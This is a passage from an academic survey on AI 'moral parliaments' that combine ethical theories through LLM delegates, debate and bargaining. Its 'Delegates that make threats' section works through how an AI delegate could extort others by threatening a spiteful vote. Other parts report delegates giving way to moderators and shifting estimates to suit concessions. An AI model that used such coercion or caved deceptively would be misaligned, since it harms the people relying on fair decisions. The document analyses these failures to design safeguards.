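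An and Du also used the 50 test scenarios to pick the best point in training, so the results look somewhat better than they would on new scenarios. The deontology score peaked halfway through training and then fell. Training for virtue ethics only lowered the virtue ethics score, possibly because the model already leaned that way. Claude wrote all the correct answers, so the test measures agreement with Claude's version of each theory.

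Those versions usually agreed. After An and Du removed the scenarios where all three theories chose the same action, only 171 of 680 were left. In one of these, a wounded enemy soldier would soon be able to fight again. Utilitarianism favoured killing him, and the other two theories opposed it. The theories may really agree about most hard cases, or the versions that a single model produces may be too much alike. The second possibility would be bad for a parliament, because its delegates would agree for reasons unrelated to the theories.

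Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, studied how a range of language models reason when nobody assigns them a theory. They gave the models 640 trolley problems in which a self-driving car with failed brakes had to hit one of two groups. A judge model sorted the reasons in each response into 16 types, half of them consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and half deontological, such as protecting the vulnerable. On a scale from −1 (entirely deontological) to 1 (entirely consequentialist), the models averaged 0.05 when they reasoned before choosing and 0.23 when they chose first and explained afterwards. The models also saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first.

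The reasons a model gave before its decision also predicted that decision better than those it gave afterwards. This suggests a delegate should reason before it gives a score, although Samway and colleagues caution that even this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Every model also gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal, and the difference was greater in more capable models. This may be sensible for a model that draws on several theories, but a delegate for one theory would have to avoid this shift. A model's vocabulary is also an unreliable guide to the theory it follows. Samway and colleagues class appeals to the equal value of every life as deontological, but models that made them often were also more likely to save the larger group. A reward for using the right words, like the one in An and Du's training,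 could therefore produce a delegate that uses deontological language while making utilitarian choices.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) examines whether a model can apply the principles of one ethical stance coherently when the prompt varies but the moral conflict stays the same. A designer could run such a check on each delegate before giving it a vote, and would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. In the experiments by Samway and colleagues, further training on human preferences made the reasoning of three larger models more deontological and that of a smaller one more consequentialist. Such an update could change what a delegate supports even if the credences and the voting formula stay the same.

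## What simulated debate and negotiation add

A formula that combines scores can only pick from the options it is given. Delegates that talk first might think of a better option or point out effects that others overlooked. Some kinds of talk protect a theory much better than others. Exchanging arguments can change a delegate's mind, and revising proposals can add a compromise to the list. Bargaining also requires each delegate to know what its theory gets if the talks fail and to refuse anything worse. A vote or a moderator's ruling then decides the outcome. Newberry and Ord's parliament relies mostly on bargaining. A minority there gets concessions because the rules let it refuse to cooperate, even if it persuades nobody.

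In three recent projects, language models discuss moral cases. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes ADEPT, in which six AI personas debate a medical dilemma and vote. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), chatbots from different companies argued about who was to blame in everyday quarrels. In *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026), models spoke for three stakeholders and voted on a moderator's proposal.

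| System | Exchange of arguments | Revised proposals | Bargaining with something to lose | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADEPT (Zohny) | yes | suggested in speeches, but never put to the vote | no | secret ballot, one vote per persona |
| Blame debates (Sachdeva and van Nuenen) | yes | no | no | none; the debate stops at agreement or after four rounds |
| Stakeholder debates (Cooper and Velásquez) | yes | yes, by a moderator | no | each agent accepts or rejects one proposal |

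Automated Parliaments would revise drafts too, but its delegates would neither debate nor bargain.

### Two panels on ventilators

In ADEPT's test case, a group of English hospitals has only 32 ventilators for the 58 patients it expects to need one within three days. Each persona is OpenAI's o3 model with written instructions that give it a principle, criteria for deciding and kinds of argument to avoid. The personas make opening statements, reply to each other and then vote on four fixed rules. Zohny ran one debate with each of two panels. Four personas were on both panels, and the second panel had a deontologist and a legal arbiter in place of the first panel's Catholic bioethicist and care ethicist.

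| Rule for allocating ventilators | Votes on the first panel | Votes on the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Best prognosis first; every 48 hours, ventilators may move from patients who worsen to others | nurse, consequentialist | none |
| 2. Best prognosis first; a weighted lottery if patients tie for the last ventilator | disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | disability-rights advocate, nurse, consequentialist, legal arbiter |
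| 3. Best prognosis first; no ventilator moves to another patient while it still helps | none | virtue ethicist, deontologist |
| 4. As rule 1, with extra points for essential workers | none | none |

Rule 2 won by four votes to two on both panels, but only the disability-rights advocate voted for it both times. The other three personas who sat on both panels changed their votes. According to the paper's abstract, four positions changed, but its record of the votes shows three. Zohny suggests that the legal arbiter swayed the nurse and the consequentialist by arguing that English law does not support taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

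A consequentialist can have good reason to change its vote on hearing this, because lawsuits and lost public trust are consequences. But this delegate also changed its estimate of how many lives the choice would affect. In the first debate, it estimated that rule 1 would save six to nine more people than rules that keep ventilators where they are. In the second, it estimated that choosing rule 2 would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%, which is about one person at most if both estimates refer to the same 58 patients. Zohny finds the new reasoning opaque and "adaptively convenient". A delegate does not defend its theory very well if it lowers its estimate of the harm from a concession just as it makes that concession.

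Zohny ran each panel once, at a setting that makes the model's answers vary, so the apparent effect of the two new members may also be chance variation between runs. The personas did not vote before the debate, so the results can't show whether the discussion changed any votes. The care ethicist also supported its claims with two inaccurate citations. Zohny adds that rule 2 may have won both times because o3 leans towards answers that look fair and uncontroversial, whichever personas it plays.

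Each persona has one vote, regardless of how much credence a designer gives its view. If votes had been weighted by credence, with 50% for consequentialism and 10% for each of the other five personas, rule 1 would have won the first debate by 60% to 40%. The fixed ballot also excluded possible compromises. On the first panel, the nurse proposed a version of rule 1 with a trial of five to seven days and adjustments for disabled patients. This might have attracted other votes, but it wasn't on the ballot. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, a blog post about the project, lists amendments, bargaining and hybrid policies as possible next steps.

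### How the order of speaking changes the verdict

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran far more debates, so their results are better evidence of how language models behave when they disagree. They collected 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing those on which human commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then debated the posts. The researchers assigned the models no moral theories and told them to prioritize finding the correct verdict. The models could pick from five verdicts, including that everyone or nobody was at fault.

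In one version, two models answered at the same time, read each other's answers and answered again, for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 and Claude gave the same verdict in the first round on 66% of the posts, agreed later on another 25% and never agreed on 9%. Claude changed its first verdict on 28% of the posts, and GPT-4.1 on only 3%.

In another version the models took turns, and GPT-4.1 no longer looked stubborn. When GPT-4.1 answered after Claude, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time. When Claude answered second, they did so only 40% of the time, less often than when neither could see the other's answer.

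Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated these tendencies with a statistical model. They estimated that each earlier speaker who gives a particular verdict in the same round multiplies GPT-4.1's odds of giving that verdict by 9.2. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so if GPT-4.1 would otherwise give a verdict 30% of the time, it gives that verdict about 80% of the time after one other model has given it. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, which is practically no effect.

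In a parliament built this way, a theory's influence could depend on when its delegate spoke and which model played the delegate. Randomizing the speaking order would even out the effect of order over many decisions, but it would not make a theory's influence depend on its credence. These three models are now old, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen caution that newer ones may behave differently, so a designer would have to repeat the measurements on whichever model she used.

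The instructions also affected how readily models changed their verdicts. When the prompt weighted consensus and correctness equally, all three changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often. When it told them to convince their opponent, they changed their verdicts less and agreed much less. A designer can therefore make delegates more or less willing to change their verdicts with one sentence in the prompt, although GPT-4.1 was still the least flexible when consensus had equal weight.

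When debates ended in agreement, the models' reasons had also become more alike. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model list up to five values that each answer appealed to, such as honesty or personal autonomy. Among debates that began with disagreement, the overlap between the two lists rose by 30–60% if the models eventually agreed, and by only 6–17% if they did not. That is encouraging if the aim is to find the right answer together. In a compromise, however, each side keeps its own standards and accepts a policy that does fairly well by them. Convergence may therefore be a bad sign for delegates, because a Kantian delegate that adopts the utilitarian's values leaves Kantian ethics unrepresented.

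### When agreement rises from 6% to 95%

Cooper and Velásquez first prompted models individually to tell a moral dilemma as a story in five parts: who is deciding, who else is affected, what might follow from each action, what remains uncertain and what to do. Across four models, this reduced the share of answers that named at most one affected party from 15–31% to about 1% or less. They then used the prompt with three agents, which spoke for the person deciding, the person most affected and a third party, and tried four ways of running the debate.

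| Procedure | Debates in which all three agreed |
|---|---|
| Debate, then each agent picks from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| The same, but agents may propose new actions | 9% |
| A moderator writes a synthesis; agents accept it, accept it with changes, or reject it | 0% |
| The moderator works the requested changes into one proposal; agents accept or reject it | 95% |

Under the third procedure, no agent rejected the synthesis, but each wanted a different change, so no debate ended in full agreement. The last step then changed two things at once. The moderator addressed nearly all the requested changes, and the agents could no longer ask for more. Cooper and Velásquez could have separated the two effects by incorporating the requests but still letting agents ask for changes, or by requiring a yes-or-no answer to the unrevised synthesis. The 95% refers to 78 of the 82 debates that reached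 the final vote. Another 18 produced no synthesis and did not reach the vote.

The researchers repeated the procedure on 30 everyday dilemmas with two models, for 60 debates in total. In 22 the agents agreed before the final vote, and in 35 of the other 38 they all accepted the moderator's proposal. That makes 57 debates ending in agreement, although the paper reports 60 of 60. Using a moderator from a different company made little difference in the original cases, where the rate of full agreement was 88% instead of 90%.

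The storytelling prompt does not explain the rise. In a separate test with 60 debates per prompt, Cooper and Velásquez changed only the agents' prompt and kept the procedure and moderator the same. All three agents agreed in 52% of debates with the storytelling prompt and in 63% with an ordinary instruction to think step by step. A third prompt, optimised by a program for answers from a single model, led to agreement in only 32%. The seven-debate difference between the first two prompts could be chance, but it does not support the idea that the story format makes agents agree.

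Cooper and Velásquez interpret acceptance as evidence that agents revise their positions once their objections are met. The few refusals fit this reading. In the original cases, agents rejected the final proposal in 4 of 246 votes, always when one party's request would have undermined another's interests. Some of these refusals came in a case about a whistleblower at a drug company, where protecting one person exposed another.

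However, agents that go along with moderators would produce nearly the same numbers. No separate evaluator checked how well each stakeholder did under the proposals, and rejecting a proposal had no specific outcome that an agent could compare with accepting it. In the test of different prompts, the classification also favored agreement. The storytelling prompt produced only 5 clear rejections among 126 final answers, and Cooper and Velásquez counted another 12 that contained no clear yes or no as non-rejections. They warn that agreement reached by such a procedure is not the same as the stakeholders' consent.

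A small experiment could help show whether the agents are compromising or merely complying. The moderator could falsely claim that the proposal includes an agent's request, or could include the request but make the proposal much worse for that agent in some other way. An agent defending its interests would reject both versions. If acceptance stayed near 95%, the agents would be responding to the moderator's assurances rather than to the proposal.

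### How easily language models give way

Earlier experiments give some reason to expect compliance. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024) told one model to talk another out of its choice between two actions. In 100 ambiguous scenarios, the two most pliable of the eight models changed their choice almost half the time. Persuasion had little effect on one of those two in clear cases, so it wasn't agreeing to everything. The models differed much more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. So if each theory had a different model as its delegate, the theory with the most pliable model would tend to lose, however good its arguments were. A designer could rotate the models among the theories so that no theory always has the most pliable one.

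Some changes of mind may not result from arguments. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models rewritten versions of 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, without any debate. Irrelevant edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models answered the same question again. Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view altered 24%. Changing the instructions had the largest effect. The study used three sets of instructions, which varied, for example, by asking for the explanation before the verdict or by giving no fixed list of verdicts. A model gave the same verdict under all three in only 36% of cases.

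In a debate, each delegate retells the case from its own point of view, and a moderator may summarise it again before the vote. A delegate might change its vote because of this retelling, even if the arguments gave it no reason to. Researchers can test for this by replacing the other delegates' speeches with a neutral paraphrase of the case and counting how many votes still change.

Training delegates to argue better may not make them firmer. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels under five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared them in pairs, and its preferences determined the reward. The study then tested the model's moral judgement on other datasets.

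| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story, from both sides of the same conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts a questionable assumption in the user's account | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model used "must" and "should" much more often and hedged less. Its choices changed less when the options swapped places, but it still sided with the narrator nearly as often as before and accepted other people's framing somewhat more. A designer who read only its speeches would probably think it was a firm delegate.

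The training cases may have contributed to this style. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a logic program to select dilemmas in which no action could fulfil both duties, so that the model could not score well by proposing an easy compromise. This suits training a model to argue, but a delegate also needs training cases where a deal is possible, including some where the offered deal is too poor to accept.

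### Agreement that comes from a shared model

Delegates often share one underlying model, as in ADEPT. Training gives that model moral leanings and a manner, usually a helpful and agreeable one, which can affect a delegate's answers even when its prompt assigns it a theory. Suppose two theories recommend opposite answers to a question, and the model leans towards the first theory's answer. If each delegate follows its theory 60% of the time and otherwise gives the model's usual answer, the first delegate always gives that answer and the second gives it 40% of the time. The two therefore agree 40% of the time. To a moderator, this would look like a agreement between opposed theories, although neither delegate had heard an argument.

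Discussion could increase this effect. If one delegate lapses into the model's default answer in the first round, the other reads what looks like independent support for that answer and may be more likely to lapse too. Adding more delegates that run on the same model would make the agreement look stronger without making it better evidence.

In the experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, training changed the writing in much the same way across the five frameworks. The assigned framework accounted for at most 15% of the variation in how stylistic features shifted. Words typical of Kantian ethics even became less common in answers to Kantian prompts, falling from 21.9 to 18.9 per 1,000 words. This doesn't prove that the arguments converged, because a delegate can represent a theory faithfully without its jargon. But training all the delegates with one judge could make them more alike,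 even if each has a separate prompt.

Using models from several companies would reduce the problem, but their leanings also overlap, and differences in how easily the models give way would favour some theories over others. Rotating the models among the theories deals with both problems, but it requires running every debate several times. If a theory keeps losing whichever model represents it, the losses are probably due more to its position than to the model.

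### What would protect a theory

A designer could add the missing protection to debates like these with a simple procedure. Before the debate, a separate evaluator scores every option for every theory, and the program sets the proportional lottery as the disagreement point. Each delegate must then reject any proposal that gives its theory less than its expected score from that lottery.

Options A, B and C from the earlier example score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.4) on T1 and T2. With credences of 70% in T1 and 30% in T2, the delegates' minimums are 0.70 and 0.30, so both can accept C. T2's delegate should refuse a proposal that scores 0.25 on T2, even if the moderator makes it sound reasonable.

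The lottery also prevents a delegate with 1% credence from having a veto, even when everyone must agree, because blocking a deal gives its favourite option only a 1% chance. Cooper and Velásquez suggest that in practice a refused proposal would go to a human. Referral to a human could also serve as a disagreement point, but the delegates would need some idea of what the human would decide, and the human may favour one theory.

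Even with minimums, the moderator has a lot of power. If proposals may include lotteries, a moderator who favours T1 can offer a 75% chance of C and a 25% chance of A, which gives T1 about 0.81 and T2 only its minimum of 0.30. A moderator who favours T2 can offer a 93% chance of C and a 7% chance of B, which gives T1 only its minimum of 0.70 and T2 about 0.44. Delegates who can only answer yes or no have no reason to reject either offer, since the lottery that follows a rejection would be no better for them. The moderator therefore decides who gets nearly all the benefit of cooperating. A designer could prevent this by letting delegates make counteroffers, or by requiring the moderator to choose the proposal with the highest Nash product.

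A program could also enforce the minimums itself, even when a delegate agreed to less. This would protect a theory whose delegate gave in too easily, but the protection would then come mostly from the calculation, and the conversation would mainly supply new options. Language models seem fairly good at supplying them. Cooper and Velásquez found that once agents could propose their own actions, a coherent synthesis emerged in 82% of debates, although the agents rarely agreed on it unaided. The evaluator's scores would matter even more under this design, because errors in them would put a theory's minimum in the wrong place.

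### Delegates that make threats

Contributors to a discussion of the parliamentary model on the online forum LessWrong raised the opposite worry, that capable delegates would use threats. Instead of voting for what its theory recommends, a delegate could threaten to vote for something the others consider terrible unless they give way.

Suppose the option D from the earlier example is available. It scores −50 on T1 and 0 on T2, so neither theory wants it. With credences of 70% and 30% and a proportional lottery, T1 expects 0.70 if both delegates vote for their favourites. If T2's delegate votes for D instead, T1 expects

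$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-50)=-14.3.$$

T1's delegate would then do better to accept B outright, for a score of 0. Carrying out the threat would lower T2's score by only 0.30, so T1's delegate may well believe it. The threat works even if T2 has only 1% credence. It lowers T1's expected score from 0.99 to 0.49, so T1's delegate would accept C, and T2 would get 0.40 instead of the 0.01 it would get from an honest vote. A theory can thus lose influence because it has a lot to lose, which brings back domination by stakes.

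With two theories, deleting dominated options prevents this kind of threat. The delegate making the threat ranks the spiteful option below its own favourite, and so does the target, since otherwise voting for it would not be a threat. The favourite therefore dominates the spiteful option, which the designer can delete. With three theories this may fail, as with the doomsday button, because the third theory may rank D highly.

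A more reliable remedy is to have the program set the fallback instead of the delegates. If the talks fail, the program runs the lottery over the options the evaluators scored highest for each theory, whatever the delegates say they would do. Kaczmarek and colleagues' proportional budget split works similarly, because each theory's share goes to the cause it actually recommends. A delegate could still make threats about later decisions unless the program treated each deal as binding and ran the fallback separately every time.

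None of the delegates in these three projects could make such a threat, because the systems did not penalize a failure to agree. The evidence so far suggests that language models concede too easily, but rewarding each delegate for its own theory's score to fix this would also give it a reason to learn extortion. Ecoffet and Lehman noticed a similar incentive in their voting agents, which could gain by forcing an opponent to spend votes on preventing disasters. Combining one aggressive delegate with several pliable ones would be worse than either problem alone, since the pliable ones would give in even to threats that nobody would carry out.

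### A controlled comparison

To find out what conversation adds, an experimenter could give the same delegates the same cases with and without discussion, and compare both results with a weighted average. She would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Choose cases that have a middle option like C, which a weighted average rejects at 70% and 30% credence. In half of them, leave the middle option off the list to see whether the delegates invent it.
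2. Have evaluators that take no part in the debate score all the options for each theory, and calculate the choice of the weighted average and the minimum for each delegate.
3. Record each delegate's private vote before it hears anyone else.
4. Run the debate with credences of 50/50, 70/30 and 99/1, changing the delegates' speaking order and the models that play them.
5. Repeat with one theory's stakes inflated, by telling its delegate to describe every loss as ten times as serious while leaving its ranking of the options the same.
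6. Have the evaluators score the final outcomes without seeing the debate.

The three likely kinds of behaviour give different results in the cases where C is on the list:

| Condition | Weighted average | Delegates that bargain | Delegates that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credences 70/30 | A | C | whatever the moderator proposes |
| 70/30, T2's stakes × 10 | B | C | the moderator's proposal, perhaps closer to T2 |
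| Credences 99/1 | A | no deal, so A with a 99% chance | much the same as at 70/30 |

The experimenter also needs a condition in which each delegate thinks alone for as long as the debate lasts, because extra thinking can change a vote without any discussion. Cooper and Velásquez used a similar control for their single-model prompt. It was an ordinary prompt with the same length limit and an instruction to explore several perspectives, and that alone made it rare for an answer to name fewer than two affected parties. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 52% and 63% agreement, the experimenter would need about 280 debates per condition, compared with the 60 that Cooper and Velásquez ran.

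Separate evaluators matter because a delegate's acceptance doesn't show whether the deal was good for its theory. The evaluators also should not share the delegates' training. In the experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the same model wrote and judged the arguments, so when the writer changed, the judge did too. The share of comparisons it left undecided, mostly because its preference depended on which argument came first, rose from 34% to 47%.

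Some of these comparisons already exist. ADEPT varies which viewpoints take part, and Cooper and Velásquez vary the prompt and the moderator separately. Neither project varies credences or has independent evaluators score the outcomes for each theory. The simultaneous debates by Sachdeva and van Nuenen come closest to comparing verdicts with and without discussion, because each model gives a verdict before it reads the other's.

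GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first on 464 of the 1,000 posts and later reached agreement on 290 of them. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only six debates, so at least 284 of the 290 agreements were on the verdict it had started with. If the two models had been delegates for theories with equal credence, one theory would have won almost all the settled disputes. Neither model represented a theory, so the imbalance came from the models themselves, and if they had swapped theories, the other theory would probably have won.

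## Credences, the list of theories and the scope of a decision

Every rule for combining theories depends on someone's choice of credences, list of theories and definition of a single decision. Any of these choices can give one view control of the outcome, even if the rule is sound. With the options A, B and C, for example, the weighted average selects C at 60% credence in T1 and A at 65%, and few designers could defend a credence that precisely.

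### Where the credences come from

The simplest source of credences is the designer's own judgement. This suits Newberry and Ord's parliament, where the credences express how likely one person thinks each theory is to be true. But in a system with millions of users, the decisions would then depend on the views of a few people, and a designer who wants a particular outcome can get it by adjusting a credence that nobody else can check.

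A survey consults more people, but it measures how many accept a theory instead of how likely the theory is to be true. Szabo and Modgil explicitly treat credences as a proxy for the share of a population that wants to use each theory. The choice of population then matters a great deal. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki justified equal credences with a survey of philosophers, and the general public might answer quite differently. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* leaves both the choice of theories and their ranking to stakeholders, such as owners, regulators or the people affected, so whoever decides which stakeholders to ask has much of the influence.

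Most people have no opinion about utilitarianism, but researchers can also estimate their credences from their verdicts on simulated cases. Szabo and Modgil describe a process where people judge dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine experiment, a large study of what people think self-driving cars should do. An algorithm infers what each person values, and a program combines the results. The estimates depend on which cases the researchers pick. Suppose someone would kill one person to save five or more, but not to save fewer. If 70% of the cases involve saving at least five, her estimated credence in utilitarianism would be 70%.

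Simulated cases also leave out options available in real situations. In one of Szabo and Modgil's examples, people judge that a car in a tunnel should swerve into the wall, killing its passenger, to save three pedestrians. A real tunnel might be wide enough for the car to slide along the wall, which would risk injuring the passenger and one pedestrian. People who thought the sharp swerve was a duty might then think it too demanding.

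Szabo and Modgil suggest that dialogue could help measure a user's credences. In their example, an assistant reminds a user called Sally that she used to choose holidays with good-value hotels. She replies that the carbon footprint matters more this time, and the assistant records this for later. Szabo and Modgil call her preference for good-value hotels deontological, which shows how loosely a system could label people's reasons with the names of moral theories. A persuasive assistant might also change Sally's credences while trying to measure them.

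### Credences that change with the context

Szabo and Modgil mainly propose adjusting credences to the situation, separately for each option. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either the left room, which holds scarce insulin, or the right room, where a patient lies unconscious. Utilitarianism favours saving the insulin if the blockade lasts, but the robot has too little time and computing power to predict reliably whether it will. A rule to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger needs no such prediction. The utilitarian score for the left room should therefore count for less.

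In their model, each contextual factor $g_l(x,t)$ is a number above 0 and at most 1 that expresses how well theory $t$ can assess option $x$ in this situation. The program multiplies the initial credence $c(t)$ by the factors and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$c_x(t)=\frac{c(t)\prod_l g_l(x,t)}{\sum_{t'} c(t')\prod_l g_l(x,t')}$$

Suppose the robot starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology, and the utilitarian factor for the left room is 0.1. Multiplying the initial credences by the factors gives 0.06 and 0.4, which normalize to credences of 13% and 87% for assessing that room. For the right room they stay at 60% and 40%. A more cautious version replaces the product with the smallest of the factors and the initial credence, which gives 20% and 80% for the left room after normalization.

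This adjustment can override a unanimous preference. In a second example, the robot is unsure between act utilitarianism, which requires a calculation for every decision, and two-level utilitarianism, which requires one only where no rule applies. The two-level theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, but no rule about insulin. The robot's computing power is now so limited that every calculation gets a factor of 0.1, while the rule gets 1.

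| Theory | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 60% | 1 | 13% | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 40% | 4 | 87% | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left room, but MEC sends the robot to the right one, which violates the weak Pareto principle. If the credences were 60% and 40% for both rooms, the right room would score only 1.2.

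Szabo and Modgil prove that the same thing can happen with any rule and any adjustment that meet two conditions:

1. If some theory scores option $a$ higher than another theory scores option $b$, some set of credences makes $a$ beat $b$.
2. The context can turn any initial credences into any others, separately for each option.

If all the theories prefer $b$ to $a$, but theory $u$ scores $a$ higher than theory $v$ scores $b$, the first condition implies that some credences make $a$ win. Under MEC, $a$ wins if nearly all the credence is on $u$ when assessing $a$ and on $v$ when assessing $b$, because the sums are then close to $u(a)$ and $v(b)$. The second condition, which both versions of the adjustment meet, implies that some context produces those credences. In the table, $a$ is the right room, which two-level utilitarianism scores at 3, and $b$ is the left room, which act utilitarianism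 scores at 1.

For a system meant to prevent domination, the second condition may be more worrying than the Pareto violation. If context can change the credences to any values, whoever writes the factors can overrule the people who supplied the original credences. With two theories at 99% and 1%, applying a factor of 0.001 to the first cuts its credence to 9%.

Szabo and Modgil regard the Pareto violation as a form of Simpson's paradox, not a flaw. They compare it to admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In their account, every department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university overall admitted men at a higher rate, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. The theories correspond to departments, the two rooms to women and men, and the credences to the shares of applicants.

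The comparison could also support the opposite conclusion. To find out whether the departments treated women worse, we should look at the figures for each department, since the overall rate mostly reflects where people applied. Similarly, the right room wins largely because the theory whose scores happen to be higher has most of the weight there. If we subtract one point from both of the two-level theory's scores, which changes neither its ranking nor the gap, the left room wins by 1.80 to 1.74. Such a shift doesn't affect the choice in ordinary MEC, because it changes every option's total by the same amount. When credences vary by option, the theories need a common zero as well as a common unit.

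A better defence of the robot's choice is that both theories prefer the left room because of the same unreliable forecast, so their agreement is weak evidence that the left room is better. But doubt about the blockade is uncertainty about the facts, so it gives the robot no reason to change its credence in a moral theory. A designer can put this doubt into the scores instead. Suppose that saving the insulin is worth nothing if the blockade ends soon, and the robot thinks this is 50% likely. The left room then scores 0.5 and 2, so the two-level theory prefers the right room. With fixed credences of 60% and 40%, the left room gets 1.1 and the right room 1.2, and the robot saves the patient without overriding a unanimous preference.

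Szabo and Modgil would lower the credence of rule-based theories in situations that the rules did not anticipate, such as when an ambulance has to enter a park where vehicles are forbidden. The problem there seems to be how the rule is written in the program, and correcting the rule would be safer than giving the whole theory less weight.

### How the theories are counted

Under My Favourite Theory, a system can act against utilitarianism even when the designer has 90% credence in it, if the designer lists it as ten variants. A system with one delegate for each listed theory has the opposite fault, because splitting a theory gives it more votes. Suppose a designer has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which favours option A, and 40% in deontology, which favours option B.

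| How she lists the theories | My Favourite Theory | One delegate per named theory | Delegates in proportion to credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism 60%, deontology 40% | A | tie | A, by 60 to 40 |
| Two utilitarian variants at 30% each, deontology 40% | B | A, by 2 to 1 | A, by 60 to 40 |
| Utilitarianism 60%, three deontological variants at 13.3% each | A | B, by 3 to 1 | A, by 60 to 40 |

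Only the last column stays the same. Newberry and Ord count this in favour of the parliament, because 90 utilitarian delegates vote the same way whether they form one party or ten. The protection fails if the designer gives each variant new credence instead of dividing the theory's original credence among them. This could happen by accident in a survey, because offering three kinds of utilitarianism and one kind of deontology may draw more people to utilitarianism.

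Splitting a theory into identical copies that share its credence also leaves the credence-weighted Nash solution unchanged. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that two identical theories with credences of 30% each contribute $g^{0.3}\times g^{0.3}=g^{0.6}$ to the product, where $g$ is their gain, just as one theory with 60% would. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted version, in which credences affect only the disagreement point, and call the difference unimportant for their purposes. The difference matters if a designer can choose how to list the theories. If two theories have one unit of gain to share, the unweighted solution gives each of them half. If the designer lists the first theory twice, the solution maximises $g^2(1-g)$ and gives that theory two-thirds.

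AI researchers often use one utilitarian, one deontologist and one virtue ethicist. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (2026) gives a common reason, which is that all other ethical philosophies fall in some way under these three. Even if that is true, the three don't necessarily deserve equal weight. With equal votes, if the deontologist and the virtue ethicist agree on 90% of yes-or-no questions, the utilitarian can change the outcome on only the other 10%.

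In An and Du's scenario about the wounded enemy soldier, only utilitarianism favoured killing him, so he would live if each theory had one vote. If a designer instead listed two versions of utilitarianism and combined the other two theories into a single "common-sense morality", the vote would be two to one for killing him, even though she hadn't changed her mind about how likely any theory is.

A theory that isn't on the list in effect has zero credence. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a system for teaching ethics through group discussion, with one agent each for care ethics, deontology and pragmatic ethics, and none for utilitarianism. This does little harm in a classroom, where students make up their own minds, but a parliament with the same members would give utilitarian arguments no vote. The deontological agent plays a philosophy student who often stresses worst-case scenarios.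 The developers added such details because telling a model only to adopt a theory produced vague answers. But dwelling on the worst case is not part of deontology, so a persona like this would add votes for cautious options in a parliament. In ADEPT, Zohny includes institutional roles as well as theories, and it is unclear what it would mean to assign 20% credence to a role such as nurse.

### Trades across decisions

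A designer also has to decide how much a single decision should cover. Suppose an AI assistant has 60% credence in a theory on which only welfare matters and 40% in one on which only honesty matters, and it receives two requests.

| Request | Gain in welfare if the assistant helps | Gain in honesty if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading message that would stop a violent ex-partner from finding the user | 10 | 1 |
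| A false witness statement that would get a poor family a small insurance payment | 1 | 10 |

The delegates cannot make a deal over either request alone, because whatever helps one theory hurts the other. If they can discuss both together, each can concede the request that matters little to its theory.

| Procedure | Total for welfare | Total for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes, and the majority wins | 11 | 0 |
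| Separate proportional lotteries | 6.6 (expected) | 4.4 (expected) |
| A deal to help with the message and refuse the statement | 10 | 10 |

If both delegates expect lotteries, they would accept this deal at any credence in the welfare theory between about 9% and 91%. The deal doesn't depend on a common unit, since multiplying all the honesty scores by ten would also multiply the honesty theory's expected score from the lotteries by ten. But the delegates can't make the deal if the assistant handles the requests separately.

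This is a serious problem for Newberry and Ord's preferred version, where the delegates expect a lottery but the option with the most votes wins. If the delegates reach no deal on either request, the welfare theory wins both, which is domination by majority. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that separate decisions can add up to a sequence that is worse, according to every theory, than some other available sequence. In a separate decision, the number of delegates depends only on credence, which prevents fanaticism but also means that the procedure takes no account of which theory has more at stake.

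Jenny's choices about killing and charity have the same structure, so the Nash solution is much better by both theories' standards when she takes her two questions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that a usable theory has to give similar advice about a decision considered alone and as part of a larger plan, since nobody can plan a whole life at once. Bargaining fails this condition, but MEC meets it if the issues are separable under every theory. With a common unit, MEC would also produce the assistant's deal one request at a time, because 0.6 × 10 is more than 0.4 × 1 for the message, and 0.6 × 1 is less than 0.4 × 10 for the statement. Variance voting can do something similar because it measures each theory's spread over many states.

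### Verdicts that go in a circle

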